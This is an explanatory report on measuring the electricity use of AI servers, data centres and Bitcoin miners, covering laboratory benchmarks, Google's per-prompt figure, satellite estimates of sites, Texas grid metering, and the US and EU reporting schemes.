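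An AI server's power depends on the work it is doing, so it has no single efficiency figure. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, ran AI jobs on their own supercomputer. Each server had four 700 W Nvidia H100 accelerators and two 360 W ordinary processors, for a combined nameplate power of 3,520 W. The researchers measured the chips' power every tenth of a second while the servers fine-tuned a language model (adapted it to new data), trained an image generator, and answered coding and chat prompts.

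None of the jobs kept the servers at nameplate power. As requests increased, a server answering prompts levelled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of nameplate. Sixteen servers training the image generator swung between about 12 and 48 kW, against a nameplate total of 56 kW. An idle server drew about 420 W, or 12%. The Berkeley laboratory assumes 20% for an idle AI server, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the chip readings leave out fans, network cards and losses in the power supply.

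The researchers then simulated a year, minute by minute, at two imaginary sites made up of the same servers. A 10 MW site ran training and fine-tuning, with job patterns from an AI laboratory in Shanghai. A 1 MW site answered prompts, with traffic patterns from Microsoft's cloud. They chose the average share of servers in use, and tried four values:

| Share of servers in use (assumed) | Load factor, training site | Load factor, prompt-answering site |
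|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 40% | 36% | 39% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 80% | 59% | 66% |

The right-hand column follows almost exactly from two measured numbers, the 12% that an idle server draws and the 80% that a busy one draws:

load factor ≈ 12% + 68% × share of servers in use

The measurements establish both numbers for this type of server, but they don't show what share of its servers a real data centre keeps busy. That share accounts for nearly all the variation in the table.

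De Vries-Gao's assumed load factor of 65% matches only the busiest case. At that level, the simulated prompt-answering site turned away about 15% of prompts to keep response times under ten seconds. At the training site, three quarters of the jobs had to wait, for 6.5 hours on average. A company that sells quick answers would probably keep more servers free, so 65% looks high for inference. Training jobs can wait, and a company that has spent billions on chips has a strong reason to keep a queue of them.

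Neither simulated site drew more than 80% of its nameplate power, and the training site peaked at 73%, so the researchers suggest that owners may be able to install smaller electrical equipment. That would be risky for a large training site. The researchers cite measurements from cloud data centres by Patel and colleagues, who found that synchronised training left only about 3% of headroom at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.

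Other laboratories with H100 servers can repeat the tests because the researchers used standard benchmarks and published their readings. Xie and colleagues analysed a public dataset of this kind and found that power use during training rises and falls in time with the steps of the calculation. Scaling the results to a country would require data on the mix of chips, the share in use and the cooling load, which the simulation left out.

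### Google's median prompt

Google can measure what outside laboratories have to assume, because it knows how busy its servers are. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. All of them worked for Google. They obtained the figure in four steps:

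1. They listed every model behind the Gemini app, including those that only classify prompts or route them to another model.
2. They recorded the power at the power supplies of the machines running those models, and how long each machine was active or idle.
3. They multiplied the energy by the PUE of the site.
4. They divided the result for each model by the number of prompts it served over a day or longer.

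They also calculated a narrower figure, which resembles a laboratory benchmark because it counts only the accelerators:

| Part | Narrow boundary (Wh) | Full boundary (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | left out | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The narrow figure for accelerators is lower because it covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. This accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference between the totals, and the equipment left out of the narrow figure accounts for the other 0.10 Wh. The full boundary still leaves out model training, data storage, the network outside Google's data centres and the user's own device. It also covers only text prompts, not images or video.

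To get the published median of 0.24 Wh, the researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A larger model ranked above it could therefore double its energy use without changing the median.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. Estimating a national total requires the mean, which Google could have calculated without new measurements because it already had the energy and the prompt count for each model.

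Using a median also affects the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over the previous year. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model would lower it sharply even if the longest tasks used no less energy.

### Why a company's own figure is not enough

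Google's measurement is useful to others because the company published what it covers. Someone who has measured only accelerators can multiply by about 1.7 to allow for the rest of a service like Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 without explaining what it covered, so nobody can adjust it this way. Fernandez and colleagues add that the two companies' figures are hard to compare because neither company made clear what kinds of prompts its figure represents.

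Google's measurement has a clear boundary, but it is not independent. Only Google can read the power supplies and count the prompts, and it chose the product, the month and the statistic. Google also benefits from a low number, and readers have no public record like Bitcoin's hashrate to test it against. Epoch AI, a research group, used chip specifications to estimate about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, which suggests that Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is plausible. But that estimate cannot confirm Google's figure because ChatGPT is a different product. An auditor with access to Google's machine logs and prompt counts could confirm it.

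### Independent tests of open models

Outsiders can run open-weight models, which developers release for download, and measure their energy use. The measurements depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. Elsworth and colleagues compared two published measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and found a sixfold difference, from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt.

Batching is one major cause of such gaps. A commercial service processes many requests at once on the same chips, which raises output much more than power. The AI Energy Score benchmark runs one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but overstates the energy each answer would use in a busy service. The ML.ENERGY benchmark keeps the chips full of requests. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a paper from the ML.ENERGY team, reports measurements of recent models on two generations of Nvidia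 accelerators. It counts only the accelerators' energy because they take 50% to 70% of a data centre's power. At those shares, the full energy would be between 1.4 and 2 times the measured figure.

In the broadest recent test, Yang and Armour (2026) of the University of Oxford ran 86 models on seven sets of test questions and six types of hardware, reading the accelerators' power sensors throughout (*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*). A typical configuration used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well, and the most extreme used 27 times as much. Changing the hardware changed how much energy the models used but hardly affected their ranking.

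They also tested a common shortcut, estimating energy from the number of tokens a model writes. Token counts put 18% to 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order. Two models that wrote nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy. Multiplying a service's tokens by one standard figure could therefore give an estimate that is far off, unless the analyst knows which models the service runs.

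Yang and Armour discarded the first 10% and last 15% of each run, when the chips were filling or emptying. This makes the tests comparable but removes the slack time that a real service has. Their results describe servers that always have requests waiting, and leave out ordinary processors and cooling.

Open models are also a substitute for the commercial ones that most people use. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial services, could not measure energy use without access to the providers' data centres. It estimates the figure from the chips' rated power, an assumed utilisation, the PUE and how fast answers arrive, and uses the higher value where there is doubt.

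### Reasoning and agents

Long reasoning and agent tasks both use much more energy than a short chat. Yang and Armour compared 44 cases in which a model could run with reasoning on or off, and found that turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average.

The most detailed measurement of an agent comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran an open model with 27 billion parameters on a server with two accelerators, and measured the whole server as well as its chips. The accelerators accounted for only 55% to 59% of the electricity. The researchers gave the model mathematics problems, and then had it work as an agent on 50 real software faults:

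| Task | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Easier mathematics problem, reasoning off | 12 Wh |
| Easier mathematics problem, reasoning on | 15 Wh |
| Competition problem, reasoning off | 50 Wh |
| Competition problem, reasoning on | 87 Wh |
| Software fault, agent | 830 Wh |

Reasoning increased energy use by 21% on the easier problems and 76% on the competition problems, much less than Yang and Armour's average. The difference between the two studies is a reason not to apply one multiplier to all reasoning models.

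The software task used as much energy as about 3,500 of Google's median prompts, but most of that ratio probably comes from how the researchers ran the agent. The server handled one task at a time, and its accelerators were nearly idle while the agent ran tests or searched files. The server used 63 times as much energy per token written when running the agent as when answering many chat requests at once.

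That comparison gives a rough lower limit. The figures imply that the agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, which would take about 13 Wh at the server's best rate. A commercial service would use less than 830 Wh because it can fill the gaps with other users' work. It would use more than 13 Wh because an agent rereads a growing record of its earlier steps, which takes computing that a short chat doesn't need. Luo and colleagues found that each step tended to take more energy than the one before, because it took longer.

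Anyone who buys the same hardware can repeat the test. However, the researchers had no external meter to check the server's own sensors, and they warn that one server and one model may not represent others. There is still little evidence on agents. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares five kinds of software work, and energy use is generally lowest for a direct question and rises with one, two and then four agents. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes the energy use of agents as "largely unexplored" and proposes measuring energy per successful task. That would also be a better unit for forecasts, since failed attempts use electricity. But a national estimate would also need the number of tasks, which no agent company has to publish.

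### Sites seen from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat gives a clue to the power inside. Epoch AI describes in its public *Methodology* how it uses this. Its analysts find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images, and count the cooling units and their fans. They then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

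computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The analysts multiply the result by 1.2 for the largest technology companies, or usually by 1.4 for other owners, to get the whole site's peak power.

They checked the method at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute for the towers, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard rule, within 1% of the model's figure.

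Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI had true cooling capacities for only two sites. Elsewhere it compared the model with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, and the model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference values. But the analysts had already adjusted the model using that reference data, so it may be somewhat less accurate at new sites than these comparisons suggest. They expect 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

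Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the computers at the whole site can draw 237 MW. An error of a factor of 1.4 could put the true value between about 170 and 330 MW. Cooling towers also show how much heat a site can remove, which may be much more than it produces. Even if 237 MW were exactly right, the site could use from 0.5 to 1.5 TWh a year at Google's average PUE of 1.09, depending on which load factor from the laboratory's simulations applied. The load factor is therefore more uncertain than the satellite estimate.

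Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits for backup generators were among the useful sources, although permits describe plans that owners can change.

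Outsiders can repeat much of this work without the owner's cooperation. Some satellite images are free, but the detailed ones cost money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model privately. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Estimating a country's total from the list therefore requires guessing how much is missing, and many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 MW.

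### Miners on the Texas grid

Meters at the grid connection record how much power a site draws. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has many Bitcoin miners among its customers. Their behaviour can be used to test the assumption behind Cambridge's index that miners switch off a machine when its power costs more than it earns.

*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) analyses the hourly load of miners in three Texas zones in 2021 and 2022. The wholesale price of power and the charge for transmission lines both gave miners there a reason to switch off. For large customers, the transmission charge depends on how much power they draw when demand on the whole grid peaks in each month from June to September, so a miner who switches off during those peaks pays less the following year.

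The metered data largely support the assumption. Load stayed near its maximum while power was cheap and began to fall once the price passed a threshold, which was higher when mining paid better. The load falls gradually because older, less efficient machines reach their break-even price first. At mining revenue of 15 cents a day per TH/s, which Majumder uses as a reference, an old Antminer S9 at 98 J/TH covers its power bill up to about $64 per megawatt-hour, and a machine that needs 30 J/TH does so up to about $208.

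Miners responded more strongly to power prices when mining revenue was low. At the 25th percentile of revenue, a 10% rise in the price of power reduced load by about 5%. The reduction was about 3% at the median and close to zero at the 75th percentile. In the summer afternoons when grid peaks usually occur, load was about 9% lower in 2021 and 39% lower in 2022. Majumder concludes that planners should not treat miners as a fixed reserve of flexible demand.

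These shutdowns cut miners' power demand on summer afternoons by 39%, but they lower annual electricity use by only about 4% because those hours make up about a tenth of the year. They barely affect estimates of Bitcoin's yearly electricity use, but they matter for deciding how many power plants Texas needs.

ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), its long-term forecast, assumes that about 3,700 MW of flexible load, most of it miners, falls to 50% in the summer hours of peak demand and to 15% in the hours of highest net load (demand minus wind and solar output). The 15% assumption may be too optimistic. In ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026), Charles River Associates finds that the transmission charge drives most of the flexibility in Texas but does not match the times of highest net load. At those times, the grid depends on high prices to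 make miners stop.

High prices have become a less reliable reason for miners to switch off. S&P Global reports that wholesale prices in northern Texas stayed below $30 per megawatt-hour during the peak hour in July 2026, compared with nearly $2,400 during the August 2023 peak, because the state had added so much solar and battery capacity. At $30, even an S9 covers its power bill if mining earns 7 cents a day per TH/s, only slightly more than miners earned in the summer of 2025. The transmission charge would still give miners a reason to switch off, but only when they expect a peak.

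Miners have to guess when demand will peak. ERCOT therefore tries to predict when the market thinks the peak will occur, which may not be when it does (Butler, 2025, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*). On 22 July 2026, demand passed 91 GW and ran well above the forecast into the early evening. Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* notes that expected cuts by large customers can lead forecasters to lower their peak forecast.

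ERCOT's meters also provide some of the few public readings of data centres. Butler's slides show that data centres approved to draw 2,805 MW had reached a combined peak of 1,397 MW by February 2025, about half the approved power. These figures include data centres that do no AI work and exclude those served by many city-owned and cooperative utilities. Some sites may have been new and still filling with servers, so the share could rise. Since 1,397 MW is a peak, the average draw must have been lower.

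Even metered totals can overstate demand. ERCOT's overview for July 2026 counts each large operating site at the highest power it has ever drawn (ERCOT, 2026). Sites peak at different times, so the sum is larger than the most power the grid has ever had to supply to them at once.

The Texas results for miners don't transfer directly to AI or to other states. Few AI companies would stop a profitable service to save on a power bill, and the transmission charge that prompts Texas miners to cut their use is a local rule. However, Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) quotes ERCOT's chairman saying that some data centres, as well as miners, voluntarily cut their power during a winter storm in January 2026. A national estimate would need similar readings from every grid operator, with AI sites listed separately.

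## Surveys and compulsory reporting

The most direct way to learn how much electricity Bitcoin mines and data centres use is to ask their owners, who have the meter readings. Researchers at Cambridge surveyed miners, who were free to refuse. In 2024 the US government tried to compel miners to answer a survey, but a judge stopped it within weeks. The government has spent most of 2026 preparing a survey of data centres.

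### What 49 mining companies told Cambridge

The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey had headquarters in 16 jurisdictions and mines in 23 countries, and 41% of them were listed on a stock exchange. The Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, put the researchers in touch with its members.

The survey collected facts that the blockchain does not record. Miners expected to retire machines with a combined 61.8 EH/s, or 11.1% of the network's hashrate, by the end of 2024. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI chips, although estimates based on chip production depend on one. Miners also reported cutting their electricity use by 888 GWh during 2023 in response to power prices or grid conditions, less than 2% of their total.

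The survey found an efficiency of 28.2 J/TH for June 2024, close to the projection from Cambridge's own index, which relies on assumptions about which machines are running. This agreement supports the index, though less strongly if the miners took their figures from manufacturers' data sheets instead of meters.

Surveys suffer from non-response bias when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Here the clearest difference was geographical. US mines accounted for 75.4% of the activity the firms reported, and Neumueller and colleagues warn that the survey over-represented American firms and under-represented countries such as Russia.

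The surveyed firms ran 48% of the network and had 75.4% of their mining in the United States, so their American mines made up about 36% of the network. The country's total share was therefore somewhere between 36%, if none of the miners outside the survey were in the United States, and 88%, if all of them were. An earlier Cambridge estimate, based on mining pools, put the share at 38% in December 2021, so the survey alone cannot show that it had grown. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that mining has largely shifted to North America since then. The shift may well be real, but the two figures come from different groups of miners.

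The estimate of total electricity is much safer, because the public hashrate shows exactly how much of the network is missing:

total electricity = respondents' electricity × (network hashrate ÷ respondents' hashrate)

The published estimate of 138 TWh a year assumes that the other miners' machines are as efficient as the respondents'. At 28.2 J/TH, the respondents' 268 EH/s would use about 66 TWh a year. If the remaining 290 EH/s came from machines as efficient as an Antminer S19 XP Hyd, at 21 J/TH, the whole network would use about 120 TWh. If those machines averaged 40 J/TH, it would use about 168 TWh. Actual consumption is more likely to be above the published estimate than below it, since miners who operate illegally or on very cheap power have less reason to buy new machines or answer questionnaires. But it cannot be far above, because very inefficient machines lose money.

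### The 2026 update

Neumueller presented preliminary results from a second survey at a conference in Dallas in 2026. TheEnergyMag reported the survey's estimate that Bitcoin was using electricity at an annual rate of about 190 TWh in December 2025, 38% more than in June 2024. The new sample covers just over half of the hashrate. Neumueller expected to publish the full report later in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

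The update also shows how a change in a survey's sample can look like a change in the industry. Low-carbon sources supplied 59.4% of the surveyed miners' electricity, up from 52.4%, and hydropower overtook natural gas as the largest source. Neumueller attributed some of the rise in hydropower to better coverage of places such as Ethiopia, where miners use power from a new dam. Those miners may have been using hydropower before the survey included them.

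This affects the carbon estimate more than the electricity estimate. Cambridge's figures imply about 0.29 kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh in 2024 and 0.25 kg in 2025. At the earlier rate, 190 TWh would have caused about 55 Mt of emissions instead of the reported 48 Mt. Comparing only the firms that answered both surveys would show how much of that 7 Mt difference is real.

The survey found that miners had converted few sites into AI data centres so far. About 10% had allocated some power to AI or similar computing. More than 40% of the rest said they were definitely exploring it, but Neumueller warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy". If more sites convert, there will be a greater risk that a mining survey and a data-centre survey both count the same building, or that neither does.

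### Why a voluntary survey would tell less about AI

A survey of AI companies would have no equivalent of Bitcoin's hashrate for scaling its results up to the whole industry. The four largest technology companies used roughly a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, but that fraction depends on the IEA's modelled total. Dividing the companies' use by the fraction would only give back the IEA's total, so it could not be used to check the model.

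Without a public total, researchers could scale up by the number of sites, which can go badly wrong when a few sites use most of the power. Imagine a country with 10 AI campuses that draw 500 MW each and 90 ordinary data centres that draw 10 MW each:

| Who answers | Share of sites | Power reported | Share of true power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 ordinary sites | 90% | 900 MW | 15% |
| The 10 campuses | 10% | 5,000 MW | 85% |
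| Everyone | 100% | 5,900 MW | 100% |

In the first case, the survey has an excellent response rate, but scaling its 900 MW up by the number of sites gives 1,000 MW, about a sixth of the true figure. In the second case, the same method gives 50,000 MW. A data-centre survey should therefore report its coverage as a share of power capacity. Researchers could estimate capacity from permits and satellite images, even for sites that do not answer.

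Owners also have reasons to answer selectively. A company with an efficient new site gains good publicity by reporting it, and a company short of power may not want its rivals to know. Martinez (2026) reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that fewer than a third of companies responded when a Texas state agency asked data centres how much water they used. A total estimated from so few responses could be far from the true figure.

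### The emergency survey of 2024

The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, tried to overcome non-response among Bitcoin miners by making its survey compulsory. In January 2024 it had a list of 137 cryptocurrency mines but could map the location and power capacity of only 52. Most of the mines it could locate were in Texas, Georgia and New York. Its top-down estimate for 2023 was equivalent to 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use, a range too wide to determine whether mining was a national or a local problem.

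Before an agency sends out a questionnaire, the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires it to publish the proposal, take comments for 60 days, and then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB can waive the 60-day wait in an emergency, such as when delay would probably harm the public. The EIA asked for this waiver and received it in late January 2024. It argued that bitcoin's price had risen about 50% in three months, which would attract more mining, while cold weather was already straining the grid.

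In February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, which owns large mines in Texas, sued in federal court there. They argued that there was no emergency, that the EIA had denied them the right to comment, and that the answers would expose confidential business information. The next day the judge temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in arguing that there was no emergency. In early March the EIA settled, agreeing to abandon the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had already received and put any replacement through the ordinary comment process.

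The miners had the better argument about procedure. Large rises in the price of bitcoin are common, and American mining had been growing for more than two years, so the EIA had time to use the ordinary process. The settlement the miners won left the EIA free to ask the same questions after a comment period, and the agency had good reason to ask them, because miners can add load much faster than a utility can add power plants, and the EIA did not know the capacity of 36 of the sites on its list.

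The quick route produced nothing. More than two years later, the Congressional Research Service was still using the EIA's 2024 estimate, and it listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government. Two bills before Congress, the Clean Cloud Act and the Data Center Transparency Act, would address data collection from both mines and data centres.

The EIA chose the ordinary process for data centres, but it still makes emergency requests. In February 2026 it asked the OMB for emergency clearance to collect data on backup generators. Commenting on that request, the Maine Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general quoted the agency's statement that it would publish a 60-day notice only after approval.

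### The data-centre pilots

The EIA's legal power to demand the data is fairly clear. In a March letter to the agency, Warren and Hawley (2026), a Democratic and a Republican senator, cited a 1974 law that requires anyone operating a facility engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide the reports the agency prescribes. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a policy paper in favour of data-centre reporting, traces these powers to the supply shortages of the 1970s. In 1976 Congress set up the office that became the EIA, and ARI argues that growing demand now calls for the same kind of information.

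The EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies, launched on 25 March 2026. It identified 196 companies that ran data centres in Texas, Washington State, or the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA, 2026). It sent web questionnaires to companies in the two states and arranged interviews in the third area. Each company was to report on at least one data centre.

The EIA's survey was meant to find out which questions companies could answer accurately. Tristan Abbey, the head of the EIA, wrote in a letter to the senators that the results would not be official statistics, although the agency could use them in research papers (Abbey (2026)). The results also could not support a national estimate. If a company with 20 data centres reports on one, the results do not show whether the other 19 are similar. Particle.news' *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use*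 reports that companies could choose which site to describe. Most would presumably choose one with good records, which is likely to be newer and more efficient than the rest. The EIA also gave each site only some of the questions, to save companies time.

The senators wanted far more than the pilots asked for:

| Information | Senators' request | Topics in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity use | Yes | Yes |
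| Hourly and peak use | Yes | Not listed |
| AI servers' use, separate from other computing | Yes | Only "server metrics" |
| Prices paid, deposits and cost of grid upgrades | Yes | Not listed |
| Ability to cut use when the grid is short | Yes | Not listed |
| Power generated on site | Asked whether the EIA would include it | Yes |
| PUE, cooling, floor area and year of construction | Not mentioned | Yes |

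The pilot topics cover PUE and on-site generation, so they would help anyone who estimates annual energy use. They would help much less with planning power plants, because they leave out peak use. They also would not show how much of a site's electricity goes to AI unless the server questions separate accelerated servers from ordinary ones.

### The planned national survey

Reports have disagreed about when the compulsory survey would start. Particle.news said it would be in place by 30 September 2026. The confusion probably came from announcements such as *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Senator Warren's office, which mentioned the survey and the date in the same sentence. Abbey's letter shows that the September date was for completing the pilots, including a second round in at least three more states, and that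 the EIA would develop the compulsory survey afterwards. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) noted in April that the agency had published neither a national timeline nor a means of enforcement.

The formal proposal came on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the EIA plans to survey every US data centre whose computers have a design capacity of at least 1 MW. The survey would run annually from 2027 and ask about the previous year. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs OMB approval. The EIA has not published results from the pilots.

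The proposal does not state whether companies would have to answer. Abbey's April letter described a compulsory survey, and the 1974 law would allow one, but the EIA has not confirmed it. Making the survey voluntary would be a serious weakness, for the reasons above.

The EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking about 8.7 hours and costing $827, for a total of $1.16 million a year. By comparison, charges from the last four PJM capacity auctions came to $63.6 billion.

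That expected number is well below the 2,132 US data centres that Guidi and colleagues counted. The difference may be due to sites under 1 MW, or to how the EIA counts campuses. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal, the definition covers separate buildings, clearly marked parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Leaving out small sites should not affect the total much, because companies' own server rooms, many of which are probably below the threshold, now use only a small share of server electricity.

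If the form required design capacity as well as annual electricity use and PUE, analysts could calculate each site's load factor, the number that has caused the most trouble in AI estimates. A site with 100 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.2 could use at most 1,051 GWh a year. If it reported 650 GWh, its load factor would be 62%. Average load factors for new and old sites, or for AI and ordinary ones, would replace assumptions that now range from less than 50% to 80%.

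Survey results will always be somewhat out of date. In Smith and colleagues' reference case, the electricity use of American data centres grows by about 22% a year between 2024 and 2030. At that rate, a total for 2026 would be 18% below actual use in 2027 and a third below it in 2028. An annual survey is therefore most useful for correcting the base year of a projection, and planners would still need another source for the current year.

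Utilities could provide an independent check on what the operators report. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that would have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities already report their sales. The two totals should then agree once on-site generation is taken out:

operators' reported use − power generated on site = utilities' sales to data centres

This would be the closest thing to a public hashrate that AI has had. A gap between the two sides' figures would reveal missing sites or mistakes by either side. The comparison will work only if the EIA defines a data centre the same way on both forms, because a utility's meter may also serve offices or a factory in the same building. 商傳媒 also reports that federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a registry of large loads, which would help the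 EIA find sites that fail to respond.

### Compulsory reporting in Europe and Texas

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computer power to report every year. That threshold is half the one the EIA proposes. The first reports were due in September 2024, and devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power* puts the United States about two years behind the EU.

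European operators report their total electricity use and how much of it the computers use, as well as their water use, renewable energy, reused heat, and server and storage capacity. The European Commission uses these figures to calculate indicators such as PUE. It publishes totals and averages for countries and for the EU as a whole but keeps each site's figures confidential. The directive exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection, and it lets operators withhold trade secrets from the information they make public.

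Participation in the first round of reporting was incomplete, so a legal duty to report does not by itself guarantee a full count. The scheme also does not collect data on AI's electricity use. It can show whether European data centres as a whole are using more power and wasting less on cooling, but researchers still have to estimate AI's share.

Texas, where the miners won their case against the EIA, has since introduced its own compulsory register. Under a rule that the state's Public Utility Commission adopted in November 2024, mines with a capacity above 75 MW on the ERCOT grid must register with the commission and report their location, owner, peak demand for the past year and expected peak demand for the next five years. The rule followed a state law and the normal rulemaking process, so it avoided the weakness of the EIA's emergency survey.

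The Texas register suits a grid operator better than a researcher. Miners report peak power, which ERCOT needs for planning, but researchers would still have to estimate annual energy from it. The register also leaves out smaller mines, and because it applies only to cryptocurrency, it misses AI sites, even though some miners are now moving into AI. A rule based on the size of the load, whatever the computers are doing, would still apply when a site switched from mining to AI.

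### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that electricity data could help competitors, as Bitcoin miners did in 2024. Secrecy is already normal for data centres. Warren's office notes that their contracts with utilities are often confidential and that public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The objection has some merit for data on a single site. Anyone who knows a site's capacity and annual electricity use can calculate its load factor and learn how busy the owner's chips are. A cloud company could use this to judge whether a rival has spare capacity to sell. Hourly data would reveal more, such as when a large training run began and ended.

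The same argument is weak for the existence, location and size of a large site, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of these based on satellite images and permits. It is also weak for a company's total across all its data centres, since several large technology companies already publish theirs. A company could also learn little about a rival's current plans from a figure more than a year old, because the number of chips is growing so fast.

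Security concerns also depend on the kind of data. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a campus used 3 TWh last year, but could use details of its backup generators, the layout of its power supply or the hours when it has least power to spare. There is good reason to keep those details out of public files, and they aren't necessary for a national estimate.

Publishing only totals addresses most of these objections, and the EIA proposes to do so under a 2018 law that protects information collected for statistics. Totals can still reveal a company's use when few companies own the sites. If a state has only two operators, each can subtract its own use from the total to find the other's. The EIA would have to withhold that total or combine the state with its neighbours. This would happen most often where one or two very large campuses had just arrived. Local planners need not depend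 on the published totals, because the utility that serves those campuses has their meter readings.

Seven technology companies signed a pledge in March 2026 to pay for the generation and grid upgrades their data centres require, and Senators Warren and Hawley asked for public data partly to check that they keep it. National totals cannot show whether a particular company has done so. That would take either company-level publication or a regulator with access to the individual records. Combining such checks with the EIA's survey could make its estimates less accurate, because companies that expect an agency to use their answers against them have a reason to answer narrowly.

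In one workable arrangement, the EIA would keep its survey's site records confidential and publish totals by region, size and type of data centre, with the average load factor and PUE for each group. It should list sites built for AI separately wherever there are enough companies to prevent any one from being identified. A separate disclosure rule could require companies to publish company-wide annual totals, including AI's share, because these reveal little about any one site. Utilities and grid operators would hold the hourly readings, which they need to keep the power on.

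## Connection requests and utility load forecasts

Utilities have to decide what to build before a new data centre starts using electricity. The evidence they use most is the connection request, in which a developer asks to draw a stated amount of power at a particular site. Unlike chip counts or national models, requests give planners a place and a date. But filing one has usually cost developers little, and many of the proposed projects will never open.

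### From a request to a charge on bills

In the territory of PJM, the largest US grid operator, a request can reach customers' bills in five steps:

1. A developer asks the local utility for power and may pay for an engineering study of the connection.
2. The utility sends PJM a list of large projects it expects, separate from its ordinary load forecast, which would miss them.
3. PJM reviews the list from September to November and publishes its own forecast in January.
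4. PJM buys generating capacity at auction to cover the forecast. A higher forecast tends to raise the price.
5. PJM simulates the grid at the forecast load, with some equipment out of service, to find lines that would overload. Transmission companies build the upgrades, and customers pay for them over many years.

The charges can therefore begin long before the data centre starts operating. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* that PJM's capacity charges have risen more than tenfold since May 2025.

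The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Inflated Ohio Utility Load Forecasts Drive Electric Prices Higher* (2026) argues that much of this cost is unnecessary. It cites PJM's independent market monitor, who found that forecasts of unbuilt data centres had raised capacity costs by $21.3 billion over three years, compared with $1.8 billion for data centres already built. But an auction buys capacity for a future year, so much of the growth it has to cover will come from sites still under construction. How much of the $21.3 billion was wasted depends on how many of those sites open on time.

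The association's argument about incentives is stronger. Transmission and distribution companies earn money from what they build, and customers bear the risk if a new line proves unnecessary. A grid operator that fears blackouts also has reason to prefer a high forecast. The association's members pay the resulting bills, so it has an interest in keeping them low.

### How requests overstate demand

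Developers often approach several utilities about the same project because they don't know which can supply power soonest. Xie and colleagues call this rational for the developer but warn that planners who add up the requests will count the project several times. They compare these requests with the queues for new power plants, where historically less than a quarter of wind, solar and storage projects have begun operating.

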